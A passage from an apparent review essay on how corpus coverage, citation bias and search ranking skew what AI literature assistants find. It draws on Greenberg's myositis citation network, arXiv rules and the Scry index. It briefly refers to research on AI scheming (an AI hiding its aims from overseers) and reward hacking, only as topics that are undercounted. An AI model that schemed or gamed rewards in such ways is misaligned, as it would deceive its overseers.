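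Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on a handful of people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people write with very many others. Their measure of distance is more informative, since 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under shuffled labels.

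People who never write together may still cite each other, which Roytburg and Miller acknowledge they didn't measure. They also left out arXiv preprints, which the Claude-read database depends on.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring citation. They collected all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they built a set of 1,780 safety papers by adding papers from 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints, to an earlier collection. They then used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to record whether each paper referred to the other field at all. It found no reference in 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers.

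These figures allow a rough estimate of how many ethics papers the three-citation rule would admit. If all the seed papers were about safety, at most about a quarter of the ethics papers could get in, because the rest don't cite safety research. In the Poisson model, a 75 percent chance of no references means an average of 0.29 per paper, so only 0.3 percent of papers would have three or more. Since citations clump, the true share is probably between 0.3 and 25 percent, and even 25 percent would leave out most of the field.

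Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also scored how deeply each paper engages with the other field and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged, though I trust this figure less.

The researchers checked the model's scores by hand, and agreement was modest until they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments.

A database of AI safety papers doesn't have to cover AI ethics, but leaving it out matters when papers in one field evaluate methods from the other. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. They point to several papers which found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Those papers present the harm as an ethics problem rather than a safety problem, so an assistant with only a safety corpus could easily miss them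 when someone asks about the side effects of safety training.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of the separation in this study follows from its definitions. They count work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it is mainly about the safety of highly capable systems. They also define safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, who include robustness and explainability.

Their count also shows what an assistant would miss if it searched only conference papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 percent are mainly about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers are mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The count lists each paper under one main topic, so others may also discuss these subjects. Still, an assistant might conclude that hardly anyone studies scheming,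 in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers. Safety researchers often publish new work as preprints and blog posts instead of conference papers.

### How much of the research comes from companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability it found from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies' share is about a third, but only of the research from these eleven institutions.

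Across all generative AI research, the companies had 30 percent of the papers but 60 percent of the citations, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

This probably affects a collection that grows from well-known papers. A search for important safety papers will tend to find the companies' most cited work, and the citation rule then adds papers that build on it. A paper about how a hospital uses a chatbot is less likely to be included if it mostly cites medical research.

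The companies also study different topics from the universities. Their most cited safety work is on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while work on ethics and bias gets far more of its citations from university research. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with the high-risk uses and problems that Strauss and colleagues searched for, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. About 6 company papers and 16 university papers matched a group of keywords that included sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but their publication counts don't show why people published what they did.

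Even the citation totals depend on how the databases handle different versions of a paper. OpenAlex, the open database that supplied most of the data, contained no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected those from the company's website. The data also seem to be missing an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, and include only an earlier version with no citations recorded. For comparison, the researchers credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its generative AI research.

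The answer also depends on what counts as research. Strauss and colleagues included research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, while an earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), included only papers.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

A collection that relies on arXiv also changes when arXiv changes its rules. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, must pass peer review first. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described many of them as little more than annotated bibliographies. It had never accepted many reviews, but moderators used to accept some if they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher.

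The rule affects some subjects much more than others. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates that Computers and Society, the arXiv category that includes much of the work on ethics and policy, could lose half its papers. Experimental papers can still go straight onto arXiv, but a paper that argues a position on governance may have to wait for a journal to accept it or go on a forum instead. That would widen the existing gap between theory on forums and applied work on arXiv.

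It does less to keep out AI-generated text. Elazar and Antoniak found that such text was more common in reviews, but there are so many more papers of other kinds that these included almost six times as many AI-generated papers as reviews did.

Fewer reviews would also change a collection built from citations. A review with 200 references can easily cite three seed papers, so reviews are among the papers most likely to be included. With fewer of them, an assistant has fewer good overviews to work from but is also less likely to mistake a summary of someone else's experiment for new evidence. If it charts position papers by year, it may find a drop after October 2025 caused by the rule rather than a loss of interest.

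arXiv has since added a limit on the number of submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Since October 1, each person can submit two papers a month. The limit applies to the submitter and not to every author, so, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, large collaborations can get around it by taking turns.

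### Scry and the limits of a larger index

Scry, a search tool launched in late 2025, can include documents that cite nothing. At first it had about 23 million embeddings and covered sources including arXiv, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, the technology forum Hacker News and an archive of tweets. By September 2026 it had 10 billion embeddings and 500 terabytes of data from across the internet.

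Users ask an AI agent such as Claude Code a question, and the agent writes the search in SQL, a standard language for querying databases. It can also add and subtract embeddings. *Announcing Scry* gives the example of looking for posts about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that don't have a guilty tone, though they may discuss guilt. The agent searches for text close to

$$v = v_{\text{FTX}}-(v_{\text{guilty tone}}-v_{\text{guilt as a topic}})$$

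A broad index solves some of the problems with the Claude-read database. It can include a forum post that has no arXiv version, or a paper from an unfamiliar community that doesn't cite the right people. Access to the whole database also lets an agent count documents before it reads any. For example, it could count how many documents on sycophancy come from forums, arXiv and company websites, then compare those shares with the shares among the sources in its answer.

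The agent still has to choose what to read, and a larger index makes that choice more important. An agent that reads 20 documents sees 2 percent of the relevant ones if the index contains 1,000 of them, but only 0.2 percent if it contains 10,000. The additional sources help only if some of them rank near the top.

The wording of a query can also exclude much of what the database covers. *Show LW*, the tool's announcement on LessWrong, includes a sample request for four very different posts with more than 200 karma, the site's score from readers' votes. That filter is sensible for finding popular posts, but an agent that used it to look for research on sycophancy would exclude every arXiv paper, along with any good post that few people had voted for.

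The model can also make mistakes with sound data. One reader of *Announcing Scry* wondered how well the Effective Altruism Forum represents the wider movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The developer put the question to Scry, and the answer included a claim that AI made up 99 percent of tagged posts, weighted by karma. Another reader said this couldn't be right, because the forum's four top posts were about FTX, health and earning money to give away. The developer replied that the data were fine and that Claude Opus 4.5 had made the mistake.

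Other early users ran into the limits of the index. One was looking for experts on an academic paper and got some interesting leads, but thought the tool was limited by having only arXiv and a few forums. The same user asked which researchers were closest to the philosopher Toby Ord, and was told that Stuart Armstrong was apparently "the only researcher in this corpus" to write substantively on all three of Ord's main themes. The qualifier "in this corpus" is important because many philosophers publish in journals that Scry didn't cover at the time.

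## How selective citation made a disputed medical claim look settled

Even a complete corpus can mislead an assistant if researchers mostly cite one side of a dispute. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this citation pattern for a claim about a muscle disease.

Inclusion body myositis inflames muscle and makes muscle fibres degenerate. The claim is that beta-amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles called this likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

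### How Greenberg built the network

Greenberg, a neurologist who studies myositis, searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for every paper in English that might discuss the claim. He found 766, and 242 of them contained a relevant statement. He recorded the papers cited for each statement, 675 citations in all, and marked 636 as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. He also separated papers that reported original data on patients' muscle from reviews, from cell and animal experiments, and from everything else. A second researcher checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data.

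He then used a method from web search to find the most authoritative papers. It gives each paper an authority score *a* and a hub score *h*:

$$a_j=\sum_{i\,\text{cites}\,j}h_i \qquad\qquad h_i=\sum_{j\,\text{cited by}\,i}a_j$$

A paper's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites. A computer recalculates and rescales both scores until they stop changing. The formula doesn't take into account what a paper found.

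The ten highest-scoring papers all treated the claim as true. Only four of them had original data on patients' muscle, and all four came from the laboratory of Askanas, Engel and colleagues. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data. The four papers also didn't report how many fibres contained beta-amyloid, and their tests couldn't reliably distinguish it from the larger protein it comes from.

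Greenberg found six other papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers and reported that molecules related to beta-amyloid also appear in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease the laboratory examined. The molecules may therefore have little to do with this disease in particular.

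Together the ten papers received 214 citations. The four supporting papers got 94 percent of them, about 50 each, and the six contrary papers got 6 percent, about 2 each.

Greenberg's selection of the two groups may exaggerate this gap. He chose the four supporting papers because they ranked as authorities, and he noticed the six others because they had few citations. The papers' ages explain little of the gap, since all ten appeared between 1992 and 1995 and he counted citations up to 2007.

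### The distortions he named

Citation bias means citing work for reasons other than its relevance and quality. In this case, authors ignored papers that conflicted with the claim. The laboratory behind the four famous papers also neglected its own contrary results, so rivalry between laboratories can't be the whole explanation. One of its papers reported that immune cells produce beta-amyloid in several muscle diseases. Its authors later cited other original data on beta-amyloid 104 times but never cited that finding.

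The bias extended to laboratory research. Seventeen papers used cells or animals that overproduce the protein as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to patient data went to the four supporting papers. If the protein also appears in other muscle diseases, these experiments may not model this disease any better than they model the others.

Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. Suppose 20 papers cite a review, and the review cites four data papers. Those 24 citations create 84 paths to data (80 from the citing papers and 4 from the review) without any new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 paths on the critical side.

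Citation paths multiply in any growing literature, so the 777-fold growth isn't alarming in itself. It is more revealing that four reviews by Askanas and Engel lay on 95 percent of all paths, compared with 8 percent for four papers chosen at random. Anyone who counted each repetition of the claim as separate evidence would have become far too confident.

In citation diversion, an author cites a paper but changes its meaning. One study found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and those three citations eventually became part of 7,848 chains of citations supporting the claim.

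Greenberg groups diversion with four other distortions under the name "invention":

- **Citation transmutation** turns a hypothesis into a fact. Askanas and colleagues wrote in 1992 that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited them for the flat statement that the deposits come first.
- **Dead end citation** points to a paper that doesn't address the matter at all. This was true of 9 of the 37 citations for the idea that beta-amyloid builds up early.
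- **Back door invention** presents a conference abstract as a full paper, so a claim looks as though it has published methods and data behind it. Seven papers did this, in 17 citations.
- **Title invention** announces an experimental result in the title of a paper that doesn't report the experiment.

Some of these distortions also supported researchers' applications for funding. Greenberg requested 27 funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention.

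Greenberg tested how much the neglect mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary results available at the time. Five of the six contrary papers then became authorities. So the ranking depended on the missing citations, but the simulation doesn't show whether the contrary papers deserved equal attention, because Greenberg built equal attention into it.

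He ran no experiments on the claim, so it could still be true. The dispute continued after his study. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that the inflammation comes before the degeneration.

### How much more often researchers cite positive results

The myositis literature is an extreme case. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) gives more typical figures, based on combined evidence from 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without. Articles whose authors concluded that their hypothesis was supported received 2.7 times as many as others.

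If half the articles on a question are positive and are cited on average 1.6 times as often as the rest, they receive 62 percent of the citations. If they are cited 2.7 times as often, they receive 73 percent. An evenly divided literature would therefore appear to lean positive, though much less strongly than the myositis literature did.

The size of the bias varies a lot. Of the 52 studies, 29 found it, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences, so these ratios may not apply to AI research. *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021) later compared six medical literatures and found the bias in four. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found that positive trials of the clot-dissolving drug tPA for stroke received nearly ten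 times as many citations as negative ones.

Even a review of citation bias can miss relevant papers. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche points out that the 52 studies in one such review don't include two of his own, although both have "reference bias" in their titles and three of the included studies cite one of them.

### Whether quality explains the difference

Some of the imbalance may be deserved, because researchers should cite a large, careful study more often than a small, careless one. Citation patterns in the literature on whether chlorinated swimming pools cause childhood asthma partly support this explanation. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) found that the odds of citation were 5.8 times as high for the largest studies as for the smallest. The odds were 1.8 times as high for articles that linked pools to asthma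 as for those that didn't, but that result depended on the statistical test used.

*Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* (Kivimäki, Batty and colleagues, 2014) compared seven studies of work stress and heart disease, using quality scores that an independent review had given to six of them. The most cited study reported that job strain doubled the risk of heart disease, and it had the lowest score, 4 out of 12. The two least cited studies scored 8, the highest in the group. Seven studies are too few to show whether quality drives citations across medicine, but it clearly doesn't explain them here.

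The journal's effect on citations is harder to interpret. Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013) found that studies with statistically significant results received 2.14 times as many citations as others, but only 1.14 times as many after adjusting for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its articles are cited. Leading journals may publish better studies, which would be a reason to adjust. But Gøtzsche objects that if these journals prefer significant results, and researchers then cite whatever they publish, the adjustment removes part of the bias the study was meant to measure.

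*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) defines the bias for a group of papers as

$$\text{bias}=\overline{TC}-\overline{EC}$$

where the first term is the average number of citations the papers received and the second is the average they would have received if every decision to cite had been accurate. The first term is easy to count, but the second requires a judgment of merit. For quality alone to explain the myositis figures, the average supporting paper would have to merit more than 20 times as many citations as the average contrary one.

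A fair test would have experts score each study's methods without seeing the results, then compare citations among studies with similar scores and publication dates. If the difference in citations disappeared, quality would explain it. If supportive studies were still cited more, that would be good evidence of bias. *Selective citation in the literature on the human health effects* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2019) reports a partial version of this test for research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. After adjusting for study design, which is only a rough guide to quality, it found that positive studies were still about 1.5 times as likely to be cited.

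It also helps to read what authors write about the studies they reject. If myositis researchers had thought the six contrary papers were weak, some would presumably have explained why, but Greenberg found no paper that criticised the contrary data. His own criticisms of the supporting papers are weaker evidence, because he knew which side each paper was on.

### What an assistant would report

If someone had asked an assistant in 2007 whether beta-amyloid injures muscle in this disease, it could have correctly replied that the ten most authoritative papers supported the claim, as did 94 percent of the citations about it. That answer would have misstated the evidence even if every reference was genuine, because three independent laboratories had found little or no sign of the protein. A tool that counts citations or ranks papers by them measures how often researchers repeated a claim, and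 a language model that tends to select well-cited papers would add to the imbalance.

Labelling each citation as supportive or critical wouldn't fix this. *Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) showed that language models can now do the labelling, with 8,260 labelled claims from 127 papers on computer vision, and the models' labels agreed well with human ones. But in the myositis network the labels would have been overwhelmingly supportive, because only citations that were made can be labelled. Ding and colleagues also built their collection from ten core papers and the most cited of the papers linked to each. A myositis collection built that way would probably have left out all six contrary papers.

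Urlings and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for papers by topic rather than through reference lists, which lead to papers that people already cite. Of the 169 papers they found on bisphenol A, 60 had no citations from the others. An assistant could do the same, then pick out the papers with original data and compare their results before looking at any citation counts. The database of AI safety papers read by Claude can also include papers that nobody cites.

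A topic search still can't find results that nobody published. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" for AI systems that do research as the share of hypotheses in the literature that appear successful minus the share that are true or replicate. If 92 percent appear successful and 36 percent hold up, the gap is 56 percentage points. Reading the neglected papers would reduce the part of the gap caused by selective citation, but not the part caused by unpublished failures.

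### Whether anyone has done this for an alignment claim

No comparable network study of an alignment claim has come to light. The nearest evidence is in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which checked ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true rate of such citations could be as high as 28 percent, and only one person coded them. A paper can't cite a replication of a result it is announcing for the first time, so a low rate is partly unavoidable.

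Navaie's result doesn't show that alignment researchers ignore contrary data, since there may be little of it if few people attempt replications. The claim that human preference data cause sycophancy would be a good candidate for a network study in a few years, since there are now results on both sides. Whoever does it will need to include forum posts and count links to earlier posts as citations.

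## Whether online search and paper recommenders narrow what scientists read

The myositis researchers chose which papers to cite, but a search tool can affect which papers an author finds. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) reported that as journals went online, researchers cited fewer articles and newer ones. This was surprising because online access seemed likely to broaden what researchers read, since it gave them far more articles than most libraries had on their shelves. Other researchers soon disputed the finding, and much of the disagreement was about how to measure narrowing.

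### Evans's evidence

Evans, a sociologist, combined citation records from 1945 to 2005 with a directory of which journals were online and how far back their online issues went. The data covered 26 million articles whose journals had come online by 2006, and another 8 million that cited them. He compared each journal with itself over time, so lasting differences between journals, such as a physics journal and a history journal, couldn't produce the result. He also adjusted for the general trend over the years and for the length of articles and reference lists.

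His model gave these estimates for a typical journal:

| Additional back issues online | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| 15 years, free and commercial | Average age of references falls from 5.6 years to less than 4.5 |
| 5 years, free and commercial | Number of the journal's articles that researchers cite in a year falls from 600 to 200 |
| 10 years, commercial only | Herfindahl index of citations within the journal rises from 0.088 to 0.105 |

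These figures compare the online world with an imagined one in which the journals had stayed print-only. The number of different articles that researchers cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005. Evans claims that it would have risen faster without online access.

Evans attributes the effect to the way people search. Someone leafing through a printed volume passes many articles they weren't looking for, and a few turn out to be useful. Online searchers skip these articles, which is why Evans concludes, with some irony, that one of the chief values of print was "poor indexing". Online, researchers can also follow links between articles to see which earlier work their colleagues consider important, and those who take this as a sign of quality will tend to cite the same papers.

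This explanation is plausible, but Evans had no data on what anyone browsed or searched for. He inferred the behaviour from the citations.

Harnad (2008), in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, offered a more optimistic explanation. He argued that researchers used to cite what their libraries could afford, and that once they can read everything, they can cite only the best work. If he is right, a shorter list of cited articles could be an improvement. Evans's data can't settle this, because they don't measure how good the neglected articles were.

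### Why others found citations spreading out

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, tracked citations to 27 million papers and found no sign of narrowing overall. In the natural sciences and engineering, 80 percent of the citations made within two years went to the most cited 23 percent of papers from 1990, and to the most cited 28 percent of papers from 2005. That share of papers rose from 24 to 33 percent in medicine and from 19 to 28 percent in the social sciences. More papers received at least one citation, and the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration that Evans had used, fell. Only the humanities showed no clear trend.

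Larivière and colleagues conclude that Evans's effect is either marginal or an artefact. Their data are not enough to support that conclusion because, as they acknowledge, they had no information on which papers were online. They measured the overall trend, while Evans tried to isolate one influence on it. Online search could have slowed the spread of citations without reversing it.

The fall in the Herfindahl index is also less informative than it looks. For *n* papers, the index equals

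$$H=\frac{1+c^2}{n}$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of the papers' citation counts divided by their mean. If the number of papers doubles and citations remain just as unequal, *c* stays the same and the index halves. Larivière and colleagues say themselves that the long decline reflects the growth in publishing. The index rose during both world wars, when researchers published less.

The decision to count or ignore uncited papers can even reverse the answer, as Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) showed in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single paper has nearly all of them. An invented example with ten papers shows the problem:

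| | Citations | Gini, all papers | Gini, cited papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | Five papers with 0, five with 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Later year | Five papers with 1, five with 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Attention is wider in the later year because someone has now cited the five neglected papers. But an analyst who works from reference lists sees only cited papers, and so would report that citations had become less equal.

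Real citations show a similar pattern. Kozlowski and colleagues found that citation concentration fell by 5 to 8 percent between 1980 and 2020 when they counted uncited papers, but rose by 4 to 7 percent when they worked from reference lists, which omit those papers. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34 percent to 11 percent.

Counting uncited papers is a good way to check whether scientists overlook relevant work. Uncited papers have declined, but this doesn't show that online search helped. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing role of Europe and Asia in research. They also found that the concentration of citations fell mostly from 1990 until sometime between 2005 and 2010, and has since levelled off or risen, depending on the method.

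Acharya, Verstak and colleagues at Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, measured how often papers cite articles outside the elite journals. *Rise of the Rest* (2014) defined the elite as the ten most cited journals in each of 261 subjects each year. Other journals received 27 percent of citations in 1995 and 47 percent in 2013. In computer science their share more than doubled, to 50 percent. The team attributes the rise to search engines, which now cover all journals, index the full text and sort by relevance, so an article in an obscure journal is about as easy to find as one in a famous journal.

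Google has an obvious interest in this explanation, which the study doesn't test. Some of the rise may also come from defining elite journals as the top ten in each subject. Ten journals are a fifth of a subject with 50 journals but a tenth of a subject with 100, so the share of citations outside the top ten will tend to grow as new journals appear, even if nobody searches differently. Citations could also spread across more journals while concentrating on fewer articles within each one.

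### A closer test of online access

McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, tested Evans's claim more directly. They recorded by hand when each volume of 100 leading economics and business journals went online, and on which platform. This let them compare a volume's citations before and after it went online, while allowing for the way citations rise and fall as a volume ages.

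This matters because journals went online late in the period, and often only after an issue had reached a certain age. If citations to older issues were changing anyway, a simple model could make the change look like an effect of online access. McCabe and Snyder argue that Evans's model had this fault because it used a single time trend for all journals. With a model like the one in a later paper by Evans and a colleague, they found a similarly large effect on total citations, but it disappeared once they added fuller controls for age and time.

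They found that online access had no effect on citations when all platforms were taken together. JSTOR, a digital archive with complete runs of many journals, was an exception and raised citations by around 10 percent. Famous and obscure articles both benefited, and more articles received at least one citation. The gain was largest for articles from the 1950s and 1960s, which were hard to find in print, while the newest articles saw no gain.

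This is better evidence than Evans's on the effects of access, at least in economics and business, and it counts against his claim. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because McCabe and Snyder's data end in 2005, soon after Google Scholar appeared. Online access to old articles may well broaden reading even if search engines narrow it by putting famous articles first.

### How Google Scholar orders its results

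Google Scholar has been the most used academic search engine of the past two decades, according to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026). In 2007, Google told users that Scholar considered an article's full text, author, publication and number of citations. A later version of the statement, which Jordan (2023) quotes, adds how recently the article had been cited.

Google doesn't publish the weights, so outside researchers have tried to infer them by comparing its results with a ranking by citation count alone. For searches without keywords, such as those for all articles from one year or by one author, the two rankings correlated above 0.9. Citations probably matter less in an ordinary search, where the engine also matches the words of the query.

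Ranking by citations can strengthen the Matthew effect, the tendency of work that is already much cited to attract further citations. A paper near the top gets more readers, some of them cite it, and those citations help keep it near the top. The size of the effect depends on how strongly people favour the first results. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, mention an estimate from web search in which the chance of a click falls with rank *r* in proportion to

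$$r^{-1.63}$$

At that rate, the second result gets about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth gets about 2 percent as many. Suppose two equally good papers have 12 and 10 citations and rank first and second. If their next 100 citations are divided in proportion to clicks, the first paper gets 76 and the second gets 24. The totals are then 88 and 34, and the gap has grown from 2 citations to 54.

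Real researchers open more than one result and judge what they read, so the true effect should be smaller. A citation ranking also saves readers time if the better papers tend to have more citations. Measuring the effect of position alone requires papers that reach the top for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### What first place on arXiv's daily list is worth

arXiv's daily announcements provide such papers. The site sends readers a list of new submissions every weekday, roughly in order of arrival, with full abstracts. In a typical window, a reader saw only the first two entries without scrolling. Submissions for the next day's list opened at 4 p.m. US eastern time, and authors who wanted the top places rushed to submit just after that.

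Haque and Ginsparg separated authors who aimed for the top position from those who got it by chance. In astrophysics, they treated papers submitted in the first ten minutes as deliberate attempts to reach the top, left out those from the next twenty minutes as ambiguous, and assumed that later submitters didn't care about position. On some days a later paper came first, often because nobody had rushed to submit. They then counted the citations that papers from 2002 to 2004 had received by 2008.

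The table shows how far the median paper in first place was ahead of the median paper lower on the list:

| Section of arXiv | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, papers there by luck | Early downloads, papers there by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 46% |

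Much of the advantage came from authors promoting papers that would have done well anyway. But the lucky papers also gained, even though their position lasted only a day and did not affect arXiv's search results. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers on the first day led to a few early citations, which led to more. The absolute numbers are small. In high-energy theory, for example, the lucky papers had a median of 11 citations, versus 8 for papers in fifth to tenth place.

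Luck may not explain all of this difference. A late submission is more likely to come first on a quiet day, when the list is short and each paper has less competition. This is a bigger concern in astrophysics, where only 147 papers reached first place by luck, than in the two physics sections, which had about 500 each.

Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that high-energy physics papers near the bottom of the list also got more readers and citations than those in the middle. Their advantage was almost as large as that of papers near the top.

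The harm depends on what the overlooked papers contain. Haque and Ginsparg imagine a group of similar papers, any of which an author could cite for the same point. If chance decides which one becomes the standard reference, readers lose little, though the other authors may feel unfairly treated. Readers lose much more if an overlooked paper reports a contrary result.

### Random and personalised lists

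Some arXiv users proposed randomizing the order of the daily list. Using the same random order for everyone would stop authors from competing for first place, but one paper would still get all the extra attention that comes with being first. Giving each reader a different random order would spread that attention across the papers. In a list of 30, each paper would come first for about one reader in 30.

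Other users objected that random order would hide a useful signal, since the papers that authors rushed to submit tended to be cited more. In astrophysics, papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for later ones. Haque and Ginsparg preferred to order the list by the interests each reader registered, and perhaps also by what that reader had read before.

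A recommender that matches papers to each reader's specialty could narrow what one person reads and still widen what the field reads. Suppose 100 researchers each read the top three papers on their list. If they all get the same list, they read three different papers between them. If each list matches the reader's specialty, they could read as many as 300, although no one reads outside their specialty.

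A recommender that learned mainly from what other people read would instead send many readers to the same popular papers, much as a citation ranking does. Adding a few less-popular papers to each list would counter this, but might waste some readers' time. In a fair trial, researchers would randomly assign readers to the ordinary or the more varied lists and count how many different papers each group read. They would also ask readers which suggestions were useful, since a list of irrelevant papers can be very diverse.

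### AI as a research method

A newer and much publicised finding is that AI itself narrows science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model to classify papers by title and abstract. It identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total.

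Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Able or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

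To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers, drew random batches of papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 percent less widely than batches of other papers. Citations were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. Hao and colleagues say the most likely reason for the narrower range is that AI works best where there is plenty of data.

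Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that science covers, but their comparison doesn't show that. More than 99 percent of papers don't use AI, so AI papers could cluster together while science as a whole covers as wide a range as before. To show that the overall range had shrunk, they would need evidence that scientists had abandoned other topics. Some of the clustering could also come from vocabulary, since two papers on different subjects will look more alike if both abstracts describe a neural network.

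The study also has little bearing on literature assistants, because it measures the use of AI as a research method. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images. Large language models are also on the list, but most of the data predate them. A geologist who trains a network to classify rocks counts as an AI user, but one who asks an assistant to find papers and doesn't mention it in the title or abstract does not. Hao and colleagues also left out computer science and mathematics, which excludes most research on AI alignment.

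### AI as a search tool

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted search suggests that it broadens what scientists read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to Bing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare how reading then changed among visitors from Bing and visitors from Google.

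After the change, Bing's visitors opened books at a 26 percent higher rate, perhaps because a language model can find relevant passages deep inside a long text. The median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years, and those documents had fewer citations, so Bing was not simply sending people to the most famous papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues then compared what authors cited before and after they started using language models, with similar authors as a control group. They identified likely users from the wording of their abstracts. These users became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.3 percent less citation impact.

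Kusumegi and colleagues interpret these findings as a broadening of attention, including the shift to newer articles, which Evans treated as part of the narrowing. The age of cited articles therefore can't show on its own whether attention has narrowed or broadened. Newer papers have also had less time to collect citations, which could explain some of the small fall in citation impact.

A lower average citation count also doesn't prove that people collectively read a wider range of papers. If a chatbot sent everyone to the same three little-known papers, the average would fall even though reading had become more concentrated. Counting the distinct papers each group opened would be a better test.

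Caution is also needed because some of Bing's visitors will have ignored the chatbot and used ordinary search, and an author whose abstract shows signs of a language model may have used it only for writing. The citation data end in June 2024, before deep research agents became available, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that newer tools could amplify or reverse the effects. Still, their results are good evidence against the assumption that AI search must favour the established literature.

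### Articles that assistants can't read in full

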